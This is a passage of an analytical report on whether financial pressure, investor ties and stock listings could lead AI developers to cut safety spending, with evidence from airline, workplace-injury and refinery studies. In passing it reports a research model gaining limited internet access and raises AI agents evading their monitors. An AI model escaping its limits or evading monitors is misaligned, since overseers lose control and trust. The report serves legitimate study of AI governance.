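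Google's revenue targets could matter more. If Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and missed a target, Google could presumably withhold some of the $30 billion. Caution would then cost Anthropic more money, but outsiders can't tell how much while the targets are blacked out, and there is no sign that Google has ever threatened to do this. Anthropic also has some protection because Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%, the strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers.

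### Personal stakes at OpenAI

Some of OpenAI's leaders own shares in companies that do business with it. Many of the details came out in documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, and critics of the company collected them in *OpenAI Report Card*. The largest deal the report lists is a $20 billion contract with the AI chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras.

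Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. In total, he holds more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that deal with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. The documents show overlapping interests, but the overlap alone doesn't make any of the contracts bad. Cerebras may well have offered good chips at a good price, and an executive who invests in promising technology companies will sometimes own part of a sensible supplier. To judge the Cerebras deal, an outsider would need to know what rivals bid, what OpenAI paid for each unit of compute, and who approved the contract.

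Altman's incentives are unusual, though. He told Congress in 2023 that he held no shares in OpenAI. If that is still true, he would gain if OpenAI overpaid a company he partly owns, while OpenAI's shareholders would bear the cost and OpenAI would have less money for everything else, including safety.

In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman as part of an investigation. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine his business dealings as OpenAI prepares to list. Neither action is a finding of wrongdoing.

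OpenAI has maintained that it manages such conflicts properly. When the Wall Street Journal examined Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor said that Altman had been open about them and had followed the company's policies. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as OpenAI and Helion explored working together. This removed one conflict, but he still gains if Helion's value rises. OpenAI does not appear to have published the approvals or the competing bids for the Cerebras contract, so outsiders have to trust Taylor's assurance, and Taylor has the same kind of conflict.

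### Is this ordinary supplier finance?

The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s chips may be novel, but its ‘circular financing’ isn’t* calls the AI deals old-fashioned vendor financing, in which suppliers help customers pay, as aircraft makers and telecom equipment companies have long done. Fortune (2025) noted that many industries use it to some degree. Advisor Perspectives (2025) distinguished it from round-tripping, in which companies pass money back and forth to inflate their sales, but acknowledged that the line between them is thin. In a genuine sale, the customer wants the product and can expect to pay for it with money from someone other than the supplier.

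AI developers seem to pass this test so far. OpenAI and Anthropic each have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, much of it from businesses with no stake in either company. Anthropic also paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if it were buying chips only to please an investor.

The sums suppliers invest are also limited relative to their sales. Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of shares over nine months in which its revenue was about $294 billion. Even if all of that money had come back as chip orders, it would account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. In October 2025, UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* called the scale of the deals "significant" but not overwhelming. Both the one-fifth figure and UBS's assessment somewhat understate the effect, because a developer can borrow more once a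 supplier has invested in it or guaranteed its rent, and UBS wrote before the Ohio guarantee.

*Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026) quotes Huang's defence that Nvidia puts in a little money and gets a lot back. This is true, but the rest of the money has to come from others. The business can last if that money comes from customers who find AI useful, but if it comes mostly from other investors and lenders, the business lasts only until they lose interest, which is roughly what happened to telecom companies in 2000 and 2001.

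In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies were building networks faster than their revenue could pay for. Equipment makers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent committed $8.1 billion in such loans, Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Cisco promised $2.4 billion, according to Tunguz. When investors stopped funding the companies, many went bankrupt. The equipment makers lost both the money they had lent and these customers' orders, and Lucent's annual revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002.

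Nvidia is similarly exposed. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that the company is "double exposed" because a slump would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its customers' shares. Francis quotes an October 2026 warning from the International Monetary Fund about the same problem, which the fund called "wrong-way risk".

Lucent's lending commitments were about 21% of its peak annual revenue. Nvidia's guarantees reached $118 billion in October 2026, about 25% of its annualized revenue for that quarter. Relative to revenue, Nvidia's exposure is therefore not obviously smaller than Lucent's, even before counting its shareholdings. But Nvidia could easily afford to lose that much, because it made $65.3 billion of profit in that quarter and most of the guarantees don't take effect until 2028 or later. Lucent's operations were producing very little cash at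 its peak.

This should comfort Nvidia's shareholders more than people who rely on a developer's safety commitments. Cisco survived the telecom crash, but many of the companies that had bought its equipment did not. A supplier can also start offering its customers less generous financing. Huang left Nvidia suddenly in November 2026. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply under a chief executive less willing to finance customers. Kisner expects Kress, the interim successor, to be only slightly more cautious.

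Nvidia's customers are taking longer to pay, a mild form of a warning sign from the telecom years. They took about 60 days in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion, according to Tunguz (2026). Slower payment can mean that customers are short of money or that the seller is offering easier terms to win orders. It can also mean that more of the quarter's sales came near its end.

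The Lucent case also shows how a supplier can misuse its influence over a customer. A federal appeals court upheld findings that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar, a telecom company that went bankrupt in 2001, buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report higher sales. Morningstar considered whether Nvidia might push chips onto OpenAI in the same way to meet a quarterly target. It thought this was not happening and was unlikely to happen, because such tactics usually end badly for chip makers, but it said the risk would be more plausible if Nvidia came to own a material stake in OpenAI. Unwanted chips would give a safety team more compute but leave less cash for staff.

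## Do companies in other industries cut safety when money is short?

AI developers have too short a history for anyone to measure whether they cut safety when money runs low. Economists have tried to measure this for airlines, factories and mines, which have had enough accidents to study. Most studies find that safety gets somewhat worse as a company's finances weaken. A few find no link, and in mining, boom years were more dangerous.

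The main difficulty is that bad management can cause both losses and accidents, so a higher accident rate at unprofitable companies wouldn't prove that they were short of money for maintenance. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, described the ideal test as giving extra money at random to one of two identical companies and then comparing their injury rates. Nobody can run that experiment, so each study uses a substitute.

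### Airline profits and accidents

Golbe (1986) studied large US airlines before deregulation and found little link between their finances and their accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, thought that this study and others like it had too little data to detect one. She collected records for 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986, covering almost 1,000 accidents, and estimated this formula:

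expected accidents = flights × exp(b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. A negative b means airlines have fewer accidents after more profitable years. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident could not distort the comparison. The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience, and general safety improvements over time.

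Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise. If profits made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that strong about 7% of the time.

Bad management could lower both an airline's profits and its safety. To account for this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes the effect of some airlines always being run worse than others. The link between profits and safety became stronger, which is good evidence against the idea that consistently bad management explains it. But the method can't rule out that an airline's management got worse partway through the period and reduced both profits and safety.

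The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines. She suggested these airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the federal regulator may watch them more closely.

Later research on airlines found a less simple relationship between profit and safety. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU, his university. For every 10% that results were above or below the target, an accident was 7% less likely. Gaba and Greve found that airlines below their profit goals were more likely than prosperous ones to replace aircraft for safety reasons, perhaps because a struggling airline might not survive a scandal. INSEAD's *Less profitable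 airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* noted that safety records still tend to decline when margins are low. A possible explanation is that top executives, who know that an accident could ruin the company, decide which aircraft to buy, while savings on training and maintenance may come from many smaller decisions that get less attention.

### Debt, earnings targets and injuries at work

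Cohn and Wardlaw studied 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. The researchers compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes in its industry and state. Injuries were unrelated to the company's debt in later years, so they are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

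Companies with more cash had fewer injuries too, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so it may have come from lasting differences between companies, such as how well they are managed. They warned against treating the result on debt as strong evidence of cause and effect.

Their better evidence comes from three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with how well anyone ran a factory:

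- In 2004, a tax law let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
- During the 2000s, large swings in the oil price changed the cash available to companies that produced oil. Cohn and Wardlaw looked only at these companies' other workplaces.

Each test compared the affected workplaces with similar ones that the event had not affected. The results imply that a typical increase in cash flow lowers injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil test is weak by itself because it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. Still, bad management could explain all three results only if it coincided with three unrelated events.

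Filer and Golbe had found the opposite in 2003, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the earlier sample was small, that Filer and Golbe had not compared each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut safety in ways that inspectors don't record as violations.

Even a highly profitable company can be under financial pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies whose profits only just met stock market analysts' forecasts. Their data covered 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies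 that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others. That is a difference of about 12%.

Bad management doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it should have made injuries highest at companies that missed their forecasts, and injuries were lower there. Caskey and Ozel also linked the extra injuries to cuts in discretionary spending and to heavier workloads. But managers who will do almost anything to meet a forecast may be careless about safety in general, and the evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of that carelessness from the effect of the target.

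Newer studies disagree about whether financial scrutiny helps. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the conditions of a loan, which gives its lenders more power to demand cuts. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers talk about safety more often when presenting results. So analysts may push companies to cut safety through their forecasts but also protect it by asking questions.

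The most important exception comes from American metal mines. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations rose substantially when metal prices rose, even though the mines were earning more. When a price change gave a mine extra cash without making its current output more valuable, injuries fell. This suggests that a mine with more cash can afford more safety, but that each hour it stops work for safety costs it more when metal prices are high.

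### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and an alarm failed to go off. The liquid overflowed into a drum and out of a tall stack, an outdated system with no flare to burn off the excess safely. It formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

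The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, published its final report two years later. The board traced the refinery's condition to more than a decade of cuts that began under the previous owner, Amoco. BP merged with Amoco around the end of 1998 and soon ordered its businesses to cut costs by another 25%.

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Cut |
|---|---|---|
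| Capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| All maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
| Fixed costs in BP's first year | 1998–1999 | 23% |
| Capital spending for safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | 45% |

Several of these savings were directly relevant to the explosion. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising a dangerous startup. Managers knew that the gauge and other equipment were faulty, but restarted the tower without repairing them. In 2002, BP's engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

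BP's managers had several warnings before the refinery explosion. According to an internal analysis in 2002, the refinery was in poor condition because of reduced maintenance spending, and a related study recommended spending $235 million more. Within months, the head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode", and local managers made cuts that included new training courses. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

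By then, the refinery was not short of money. It made more than $1 billion in 2004, a record and more than any other BP refinery. Late that year, BP's refining leaders still asked for a 25% budget cut. The refinery's manager persuaded them to restore some of the money, but less than half. The pressure came from a target the parent company had set, much as in Caskey and Ozel's study.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, underinvestment and pressure to keep producing had damaged safety and left BP's refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. It also found that operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, that staff feared reporting problems, and that BP's board oversaw safety poorly. Executives were reassured by a low rate of ordinary injuries, such as falls, which is a poor measure of explosion risk.

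BP disputed the role of the cuts. A spokesman said maintenance spending had risen 40% over five years and was above the industry average (Snow, 2006, *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). BP's own investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor. Maintenance spending did rise, but earlier neglect can cause such a rise, and the Chemical Safety Board attributed much of a 33% increase in 2003 and 2004 to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

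A separate panel, led by the former Secretary of State James Baker, reviewed safety at BP's five American refineries. Baker said the panel "could not determine that BP ever purposely withheld resources", according to VOA. The Independent pointed out that the panel could not have traced failures to particular cuts, because it had not seen the refineries' budget requests. Someone checking an AI developer would have the same problem if they saw how much compute the safety team received but not how much it had asked for.

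### Why safety is easy to cut

Suppose a plant spends $10 million a year on maintenance that reduces the annual chance of an explosion from 0.5% to 0.1%. An explosion would cost the company $1.6 billion, the amount BP set aside for claims after the Texas City explosion, according to NZ Herald. Suppose it would also do $2 billion of harm to other people that the company never has to pay for.

| Effect of cutting the maintenance | Per year |
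|---|---|
| Saving for the company | $10 million |
| Extra expected cost to the company (0.4% of $1.6 billion) | $6.4 million |
| Extra expected cost to everyone (0.4% of $3.6 billion) | $14.4 million |

The company gains a net $3.6 million a year, while society as a whole loses $4.4 million. A company close to bankruptcy has an even stronger financial incentive to make the cut. If it has only $1 billion left to lose, its own expected cost falls to $4 million.

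A safety cut saves money this year, and the explosion it risks may never happen. A manager who makes the cut and moves on after three years has a 98.5% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Consultants who surveyed the Texas City refinery shortly before its explosion heard that it was more acceptable to save on equipment because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". Each year without an accident also makes safety spending look less necessary.

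Lenders and suppliers notice at once when a company stops paying them. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies short of cash often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes years to appear. He and Cohn also found that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so even people inside the company may find a cut hard to see.

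### What discourages companies from cutting

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to spend on safety, but in the example even a $1.6 billion bill is too small and too unlikely to prevent the cut. Insurance can help by making a company pay for risk sooner. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured staff. The link was also weaker in industries with strong unions and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

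Regulation may explain why Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, but it did little at Texas City. In the 20 years before the explosion, at least ten people died in accidents there, and the federal workplace safety regulator collected $77,860 in fines. That is less than $4,000 a year, which is trivial next to the savings from cutting maintenance. After the explosion, the regulator fined BP $21 million.

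A company's reputation protects safety only if customers can tell safe companies from dangerous ones. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, noted that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. Some industries don't rely on reputation alone and also use reserved funds or mandatory reports.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

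The reasons safety is easy to cut apply to AI developers at least as strongly as to refineries. A company can move chips from a safety team to a product almost immediately, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. The research is much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be. Rose had 726 yearly records from airlines and still got an imprecise estimate. Five AI developers over five years would provide 25 records, with few serious accidents and no agreed way to count them.

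The findings probably apply best to testing, monitoring and security, which resemble a refinery's maintenance. If a developer cuts these, its next model may be more dangerous within months. By contrast, cutting research on controlling future models may make no difference for years, and some of the lost projects would have failed anyway. Such research is probably even easier to cut, but an economist would find it very hard to link the cut to any later accident.

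Texas City's low injury rate also has a likely parallel in AI. A developer can measure how often its chatbot gives a harmful answer, and may well reduce that rate every year. It could still be unprepared for a rarer and much worse failure, such as an AI agent that evades its monitors. If managers judge safety by how often common failures occur, they may cut the work that prevents rare ones without their figures changing.

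The mining study may be the most relevant to AI developers, because they have been growing quickly and computing power has been scarce. Chips used for safety research could instead serve customers or train the next model, so a developer gives up more by doing safety research when business is good. OpenAI's managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute while the company was expanding fast. That is more consistent with the mining result than with a shortage of money, although several insiders also blamed the power struggle over Altman. A developer's safety budget may therefore be at risk in a boom as well as in a slump.

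## How exposed are AI developers' safety budgets to financial pressure?

AI developers usually pay for safety work from the same funds as everything else. When those funds shrink, the effect on safety depends on which bills the company can postpone, how much cash it has saved, and which teams its managers decide to protect.

### How a shortfall reaches the safety team

Fixed compute contracts can turn a fall in revenue into a proportionally larger cut in safety spending. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 a year, owes 70 under fixed compute contracts, and spends the remaining 30 on everything else, including 5 on safety. If revenue falls by 10% and the company can't borrow, it still owes the 70 and has only 20 left. If managers cut every team by the same proportion, safety spending falls by a third, to about 3.3.

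Cash reserves and flexible contracts both reduce the cut:

| Situation | Available for other spending | Safety, if cuts are even |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 30 | 5 |
| Revenue falls by 10 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Revenue falls by 10, company uses 5 of reserves | 25 | 4.2 |
| Revenue falls by 10, company cancels 7 of compute | 27 | 4.5 |
| Revenue falls by 10, company uses 10 of reserves | 30 | 5 |
| Revenue rises by 10, contracts rise by 20 | 20 | 3.3 |

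Every row follows the same formula:

safety = 5 × (revenue + reserves used − compute contracts) ÷ 30

Reserves run out, of course. A company with 10 in the bank can avoid cuts for one year, but not for two.

The last row is probably the most relevant to AI developers, because they sign compute contracts years ahead and expect their revenue to grow enough to cover them. This company might have signed contracts for 90 because it expected revenue of 130. Revenue of 110 would be respectable growth in most industries, but here it forces the same cut as a 10% fall in revenue.

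A shortage of money forces the company to cut something, but managers choose whether to cut safety. Exempting safety would only raise the cut to every other team from 33%, the figure if all teams were cut evenly, to 40%. Eliminating safety spending would cover half the shortfall.

If customers leave in a slump, safety researchers could run experiments on the idle chips at little extra cost, because the company has to pay for the chips whether or not customers use them. Cuts to the safety budget would then fall mainly on salaries and outside contracts.

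### Which developers could absorb a bad year?

Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because it publishes its accounts. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its share sales in November raised at least another $105 billion before fees, for a total of at least $250 billion, minus whatever it has spent since September. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue is about $68 billion a year. A 10% fall would cost it just under $7 billion a year, or less than 3% of that total, so it could easily cover the loss without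 cutting its safety teams.

The later years are riskier. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the commitments due in the 12 months after the filing at $70 billion, about a year's revenue at the current rate. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat, these contracts would use up about $160 billion of Anthropic's reserves by the end of 2030, not counting salaries and other expenses.

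This test is harsh, because Anthropic could cancel some of the later contracts and its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. But growth was down from 144% in the second quarter, and Nolan reported that lower prices and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic's safety budget is therefore very secure for the next year or two, but its security after that depends on revenue growth.

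OpenAI's position seems weaker, but this is much less certain because the figures come from investor documents and anonymous sources. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. On these figures, revenue covered a little less than half of its costs. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026), and it doesn't measure how much cash OpenAI used.

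OpenAI's revenue forecasts are not very reliable. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

OpenAI depends on investors at least as much as on customers. A 10% fall in revenue would cost it $1 billion a quarter. When too few investors were interested in its autumn funding round, it cut its target by $10 billion, as much as it would lose from that fall in revenue over ten quarters. It also lowered the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, roughly one quarter's adjusted loss, and a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

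OpenAI isn't necessarily about to run out of money. It had raised far more earlier in the year, and its adjusted loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter. But outsiders don't know how much cash it has left or how much of its compute it could cancel, so they can't tell which row of the table it resembles.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit depend on their parents' profits instead. In 2024, Alphabet made a net profit of about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion, so either could pay for a large safety team even if its AI products earned nothing. But AI has become so expensive that they too want outside money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale, according to a headline listed with KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

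A rich parent company can still cut a safety team whenever its priorities change. Meta made a profit of about $39 billion in 2023, but that November it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. xAI also relies on its parent, SpaceX, which has much smaller profits than Alphabet or Meta and is spending its cash quickly on AI.

### Closed teams and dropped promises

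According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI closed four teams concerned with safety between 2024 and 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The list comes from a careers website, which is a weak source, though the first three closures were widely reported at the time.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its leaders in May 2024 after months of complaints about compute, while the company was expanding fast. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left. He said he wanted to publish more freely and work independently. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion earlier that month, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the closure.

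OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had six or seven people, whose job was partly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. In February 2026, OpenAI moved them to other teams and called it a routine reorganization. That month it also announced $110 billion of new funding, so it could easily have afforded to keep such a small team if its leaders had wanted it.

Critics say OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. This would be the most serious loss, though the critics gave no evidence about why it happened. The work evidently continued in some form, since OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August to judge whether a new model had reached a dangerous threshold. The staff may have been more effective in other departments or may have lost influence there. OpenAI does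 not appear to have published figures that would show which.

Reorganization and internal politics therefore explain these closures better than a shortage of cash does. Competition may have contributed, since a company racing to release products has a reason to move researchers closer to product work. None of the four cases shows how OpenAI would treat its safety teams if it could not raise money.

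Competition played a clearer role at Anthropic. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February and could afford a pause, but it feared losing its place among the leading developers.

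According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claimed in its prospectus that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A developer that believes this has a strong reason to avoid a long pause, however much money it has.

Other developers made similar retreats despite having very different finances. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strong action against AI risk, published a report card on nine companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers share the institute's worries, so their phrase "moving the goalposts" is not neutral. If a shortage of money were the main cause, Google and Meta should have been the last to retreat,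 whereas competition explains why all four did.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are the best evidence that a loss-making developer will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. In August it paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

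Constantin attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to internal test results for an unreleased model called Astra. On August 7, Astra did so well in those tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached "critical", a danger level in the company's framework for cyber risk.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. During the pause, Reuters (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

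These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot. By its adjusted figures, the company spent about $227 million a day in the third quarter. If the August pause wasted a tenth of that spending for two weeks, which is only an illustrative guess, the loss was about $320 million. The timing was also awkward because OpenAI was seeking new investors, who would presumably have liked to see a new flagship product. *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) described that effort two days after the report about the shelved model.

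But the pauses did not threaten OpenAI's survival. Its revenue rose almost 50% in the quarter that contained most of both pauses, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had strong commercial reasons to prevent another break-in. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks after a serious warning, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a delay of a year or pause after a warning that the public never heard about.

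OpenAI's own staff were not sure that it had slowed down enough. On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI also reported its researchers now used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of their own.

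OpenAI also promised not to bill customers for the compute its new monitoring uses, even though it was already losing money. The promise shows some willingness to pay for safety, but it may make the monitoring easier to cut later. A separate customer fee would cover the cost of monitoring. Without one, OpenAI has to fund monitoring from its general budget, and in a bad year managers would see it as a cost that brings in no revenue.

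A reputation for safety can protect a developer's safety budget if customers or recruits value it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter, although the two companies count sales through partners differently. But Landymore attributed Anthropic's success with businesses to its coding tools, and it is hard to know how many customers would leave if the company spent less on safety.

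Anthropic's reputation may matter more to its researchers than to its customers. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over safety concerns and joined a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If enough potential recruits agreed, Anthropic would lose staff over its reputation well before it lost customers.

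Competition could also weaken safeguards. Developers have made their models more cautious about dangerous questions, but Chinese open models may answer them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether American companies would then rethink some of their guardrails.

### Does going public make cuts more likely?

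People disagree about whether Anthropic's stock market listing makes its safety work more secure. Critics expect shareholders to punish the company for expensive safety precautions. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if, for example, delaying a model for a couple of months of extra tests hurts profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to pressure the company.

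Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the listing had put the company in a stronger financial position and would strengthen its resolve "to do the right thing". Selling shares does raise money that a company never has to repay. Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, and existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic keeps the money it raised even if the shares later trade at a lower price.

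Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Investors could not demand their money back, but the fall makes it more expensive for Anthropic to sell more shares, and it may have to offer staff more of them to match the pay they expect.

A listing also makes false promises riskier, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them, and Anthropic now has many investors. The threat of a lawsuit is weak when a promise has no amount or date, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that the company broke it.

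Studies of other industries give some support to both views. Extra cash seemed to make workplaces safer, while pressure to meet earnings forecasts seemed to make them more dangerous. But most of the companies in those studies had ordinary shareholders, and Anthropic's outside investors can't replace its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which effectively lets them choose the other three.

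The arrangement is designed to outlast the founders. KSL reported that once most of them have gone, the board will split into three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms. An investor who wanted control would have to wait through several elections. Most large American companies have abandoned this structure because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, but here that effect is intended.

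Anthropic has less protection against its own founders and staff. They can dissolve the Trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Tallarita thought founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each on average. A long delay could now cost an average employee millions of dollars, though many joined because they cared about safety, and people who are already rich may feel freer to resist commercial pressure.

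The Trust does not control the safety budget either. It elects directors, who could replace a chief executive for cutting too much, but only if they knew about the cuts. Even the power to stop a dangerous release is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

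Investors can put pressure on OpenAI even though it is a private company. After the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from investors and staff brought him back four days later. A later review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, but the episode shows how hard it is for directors to use a legal power against people who own or finance the company. OpenAI's effort to raise money in late 2026 gives large private investors another chance to set conditions, and outsiders may never learn what they asked for.

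A listing could make OpenAI less dependent on a few backers, but it would also expose the company to quarterly forecasts. The Foundation would presumably still appoint the board. Stokel-Walker reported that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus does not appear to give its Trust as strong a formal power over individual models. But most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so many of the people who oversee the committee are responsible for the company's finances.

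## What does the law make AI developers disclose?

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require an AI developer to publish how much money, compute or staff it gives to safety. AI laws mostly cover safety procedures, and the older laws that protect investors and consumers mostly punish misleading claims. Some of these rules could give a spending pledge legal force, depending on where the developer made it.

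### AI laws in California, New York and the European Union

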